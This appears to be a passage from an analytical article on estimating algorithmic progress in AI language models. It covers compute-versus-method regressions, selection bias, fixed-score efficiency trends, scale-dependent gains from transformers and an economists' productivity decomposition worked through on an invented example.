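Results from one benchmark may not carry over to others. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the shared multiple is 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models is 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Compute's share of the best model's performance is lower, at 73%, but still by far the largest.

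The sample also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data do not include the compute that models use while answering. Mertens and colleagues report that including these models makes frontier progress less dependent on training compute. The frontier has risen faster since September 2024 without faster growth in training compute, so the split for 2022 to early 2025 is a poor guide to what has driven progress since then.

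### Compute that depends on the quality of the methods

The regression can separate the effects of compute and release date only if some models used an unusual amount of compute for their date. If all models released in the same month used the same amount, and that amount grew steadily, the two effects would be impossible to distinguish. The 809 models avoid this extreme, with those at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. But developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are.

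Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out the resulting error. He examines *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study with Ho as first author, which treats all developers' methods as equally good at any given date. Rearranged, and applied to compute instead of the amount of training data, his result is

estimated rate = (r − g · κ) / (1 + κ),

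where r is the true growth rate of efficiency and g is the growth rate of compute, both in natural logarithms. The number κ describes how efficiency varies with compute among models of the same date. If κ is 0.2, developers that use twice as much compute as their contemporaries also have methods that are about 15% more efficient.

If efficiency actually triples each year while compute grows fivefold, a κ of 0.2 gives an estimate of only 1.9-fold a year, because the regression attributes to compute some gains that came from better methods. With a κ of −0.2, the estimate is 5.9-fold. κ could be positive because the companies with the largest budgets may also have the best researchers, or negative because a company with better methods may need less compute to stay ahead.

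Whitfill offers one piece of evidence about the size of the error. In experiments that hold methods fixed, a model's prediction error falls as training data grows, with an exponent of 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that the study overstates the growth rate of efficiency ninefold, and that an estimated threefold yearly gain should be about 13%. He calls this a first-pass estimate, since the studies could differ for many other reasons.

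Developer effects remove part of this bias. A company with consistently better methods and more compute no longer distorts the slope, because the regression compares its models with one another. The bias remains if a company changes its compute when its methods improve. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

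### Progress at a fixed score

The frontier trend shows the best score that developers could reach as compute grew. Progress can also be measured by the compute needed to reach a fixed score. For a corrected MMLU-Pro score of 15%, the least compute used by a major developer fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations (Google's Flan-UL2) to 10^21.4 (Nvidia's Minitron 4B). In the regression, shared progress and the switch from Google to Nvidia contributed about equally to this reduction. Mertens and colleagues find an 8,000-fold reduction when they include small developers.

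Both trends can be steep at once. Someone who wants to know when a small company will be able to build a model as good as today's best needs the fixed-score trend, but a forecast of the next record still requires the frontier trend.

Small models, unlike frontier models, can also learn from a larger model's output, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result with the original as its teacher. A developer starting without a larger model would have needed more compute to do the same.

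The number of models affects the fixed-score trend as well as the frontier. If the residuals are normally distributed, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles means that one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3. The best of 10 models would then be 9 times as efficient as the average, and the best of 100 about 38 times. Having ten times as many models would therefore by itself reduce the compute needed for a given score about fourfold.

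### Estimates of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* provides one of several estimates of shared algorithmic progress. It fitted a formula in which a model's prediction error falls with larger size, more training data and a later release date. For models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The study covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its estimate includes gains from both better data and better algorithms, which the study could not separate.

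Alongside their index of benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. They wrote a model's ability as k · ln C + b, where C is compute, k is the gain from compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families and found an average k of 0.168. Among record models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year.

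The result depends heavily on k, for the same reason that the multiples of Mertens and colleagues depend on β. With only the Llama 2 models, k is 0.20 and the yearly gain is about fourfold. With the Llama 3.1 models, k is 0.12 and the gain is about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The simplest method tracks the least compute any model has used to reach a given score and measures how fast that amount falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, one such analysis found a median rate of 16-fold a year across score levels. An average that gave more weight to levels with more data was about 57-fold a year.

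| Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, with a term for date | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Benchmark ability, k from Llama families | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Benchmark ability, k from all models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Benchmark ability, compute and date fitted together | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Smallest compute at fixed scores, 2023 to 2025 | 16- or 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 |

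The first four ranges are 95% intervals, and the second spans the three Llama families. The last range runs from the slowest to the fastest rate among the score levels. The three rows on benchmark ability come from the same study, so they differ more because of the choice of method than the choice of models.

A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the highest estimate. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any later model that matches it looks like a breakthrough in efficiency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level about a week after Grok 3 with much less compute, but training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute.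 Extended over a year, that rate would give a 5^12-fold gain, or more than 200 million-fold.

The mechanism in the objection is real but does not explain the whole result. Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The fixed-score method also overstates progress in training because reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used while answering, and developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks. In addition, the method measures catching up with an existing model, which distillation makes easier.

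Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. An interval that wide seems reasonable given the spread in the table. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue very differently at 2-fold a year than at 50-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even a perfect estimate might not separate compute from shared progress, because some new methods help more when developers use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

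Between those two points, the advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses for notable models, measured efficiency rises 1.8-fold a year even if nobody invents anything new. This would look like steady algorithmic progress, though it comes from applying one old invention at increasing scale.

The efficiency gain since LSTMs exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to 10^23 operations. Most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and those on LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude. The result is stronger evidence that some efficiency gains depend on scale than of how large those gains are at the frontier.

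If such gains are large, the regression's division between compute and shared progress is partly arbitrary. Much of the gain from the transformer depended on growing compute, which would itself have brought smaller gains without the transformer. A forecast based on constant compute and algorithmic progress at its past rate would then be too optimistic.

### The economists' decomposition of productivity

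A regression separates causes such as compute and methods. Economists who study industries use another tool to find whose improvement raised an average. An industry's productivity can grow because existing factories improve, because production shifts to the more productive ones, or because good factories open and poor ones close.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, separate these sources. Let p be a producer's productivity, s its share of the industry's output, and P the industry average weighted by those shares. The change in P between two dates is the sum of five terms, where the subscript 0 marks the starting date:

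- within: the sum of s₀ · Δp over continuing producers
- between: the sum of (p₀ − P₀) · Δs over continuing producers
- cross: the sum of Δp · Δs over continuing producers
- entry: the sum of s · (p − P₀) over new producers
- exit: minus the sum of s₀ · (p₀ − P₀) over producers that closed.

In an invented example, p is the score of each AI developer's main model and s is its share of use. Developer C leaves the market and developer D enters.

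| Developer | Score, period 1 | Share, period 1 | Score, period 2 | Share, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 50% | 150 | 40% |
| B | 130 | 30% | 145 | 40% |
| C | 120 | 20% | – | – |
| D | – | – | 155 | 20% |
| Weighted average | 133 | | 149 | |

The average rises by 16 points. Improvement within A and B, the continuing developers, contributes 9.5 points, or about 60% of the rise. The between term is −1.0, because use moved from A, which was above average at the start, to B, which was below. The cross term is +0.5, because B improved more than A and gained share. D's entry adds 4.4 points and C's exit adds 2.6.

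A related version compares each producer with the average of both periods instead of the starting average, and weights each producer's improvement by its average share. In the example, the within term becomes 9.75, entry falls to 2.8 and exit rises to 4.2. Foster and colleagues prefer the first version but note that the second is less sensitive to errors in measuring output and inputs.

In the manufacturing studies they reviewed, improvement within factories accounted for 23% to 100% of growth in multifactor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). The results differ partly because the studies covered different lengths of time. Factories less than a year old employed about 1% of US manufacturing workers, while those less than ten years old employed 26%. The entry of new factories therefore matters more over longer periods. In AI, the entry of new models would matter much sooner,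 because developers replace their main models within months.

None of the studies of AI progress discussed here uses this decomposition. Mertens and colleagues come closest, but their developer effects involve no market shares and no terms for entry or exit. Applying the decomposition to AI would require data on how much people use each model, and a careful choice of unit. If the units are models instead of developers, every model in the second period of the example is new, so entry accounts for all 16 points even though the industry is the same.

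The frontier is a harder case because it gives the best model a share of 100% and all others zero. In the example, it rises from A's 140 to D's 155. The within term is +10 for A's improvement, the cross term is −10 because A lost its whole share, and entry is +15. The formula attributes the entire gain to D. But if D had never entered, A would have raised the frontier to 150, so D's entry added only 5 points. For a frontier, removing a developer and recalculating the frontier measures its contribution better than the economists' formula.
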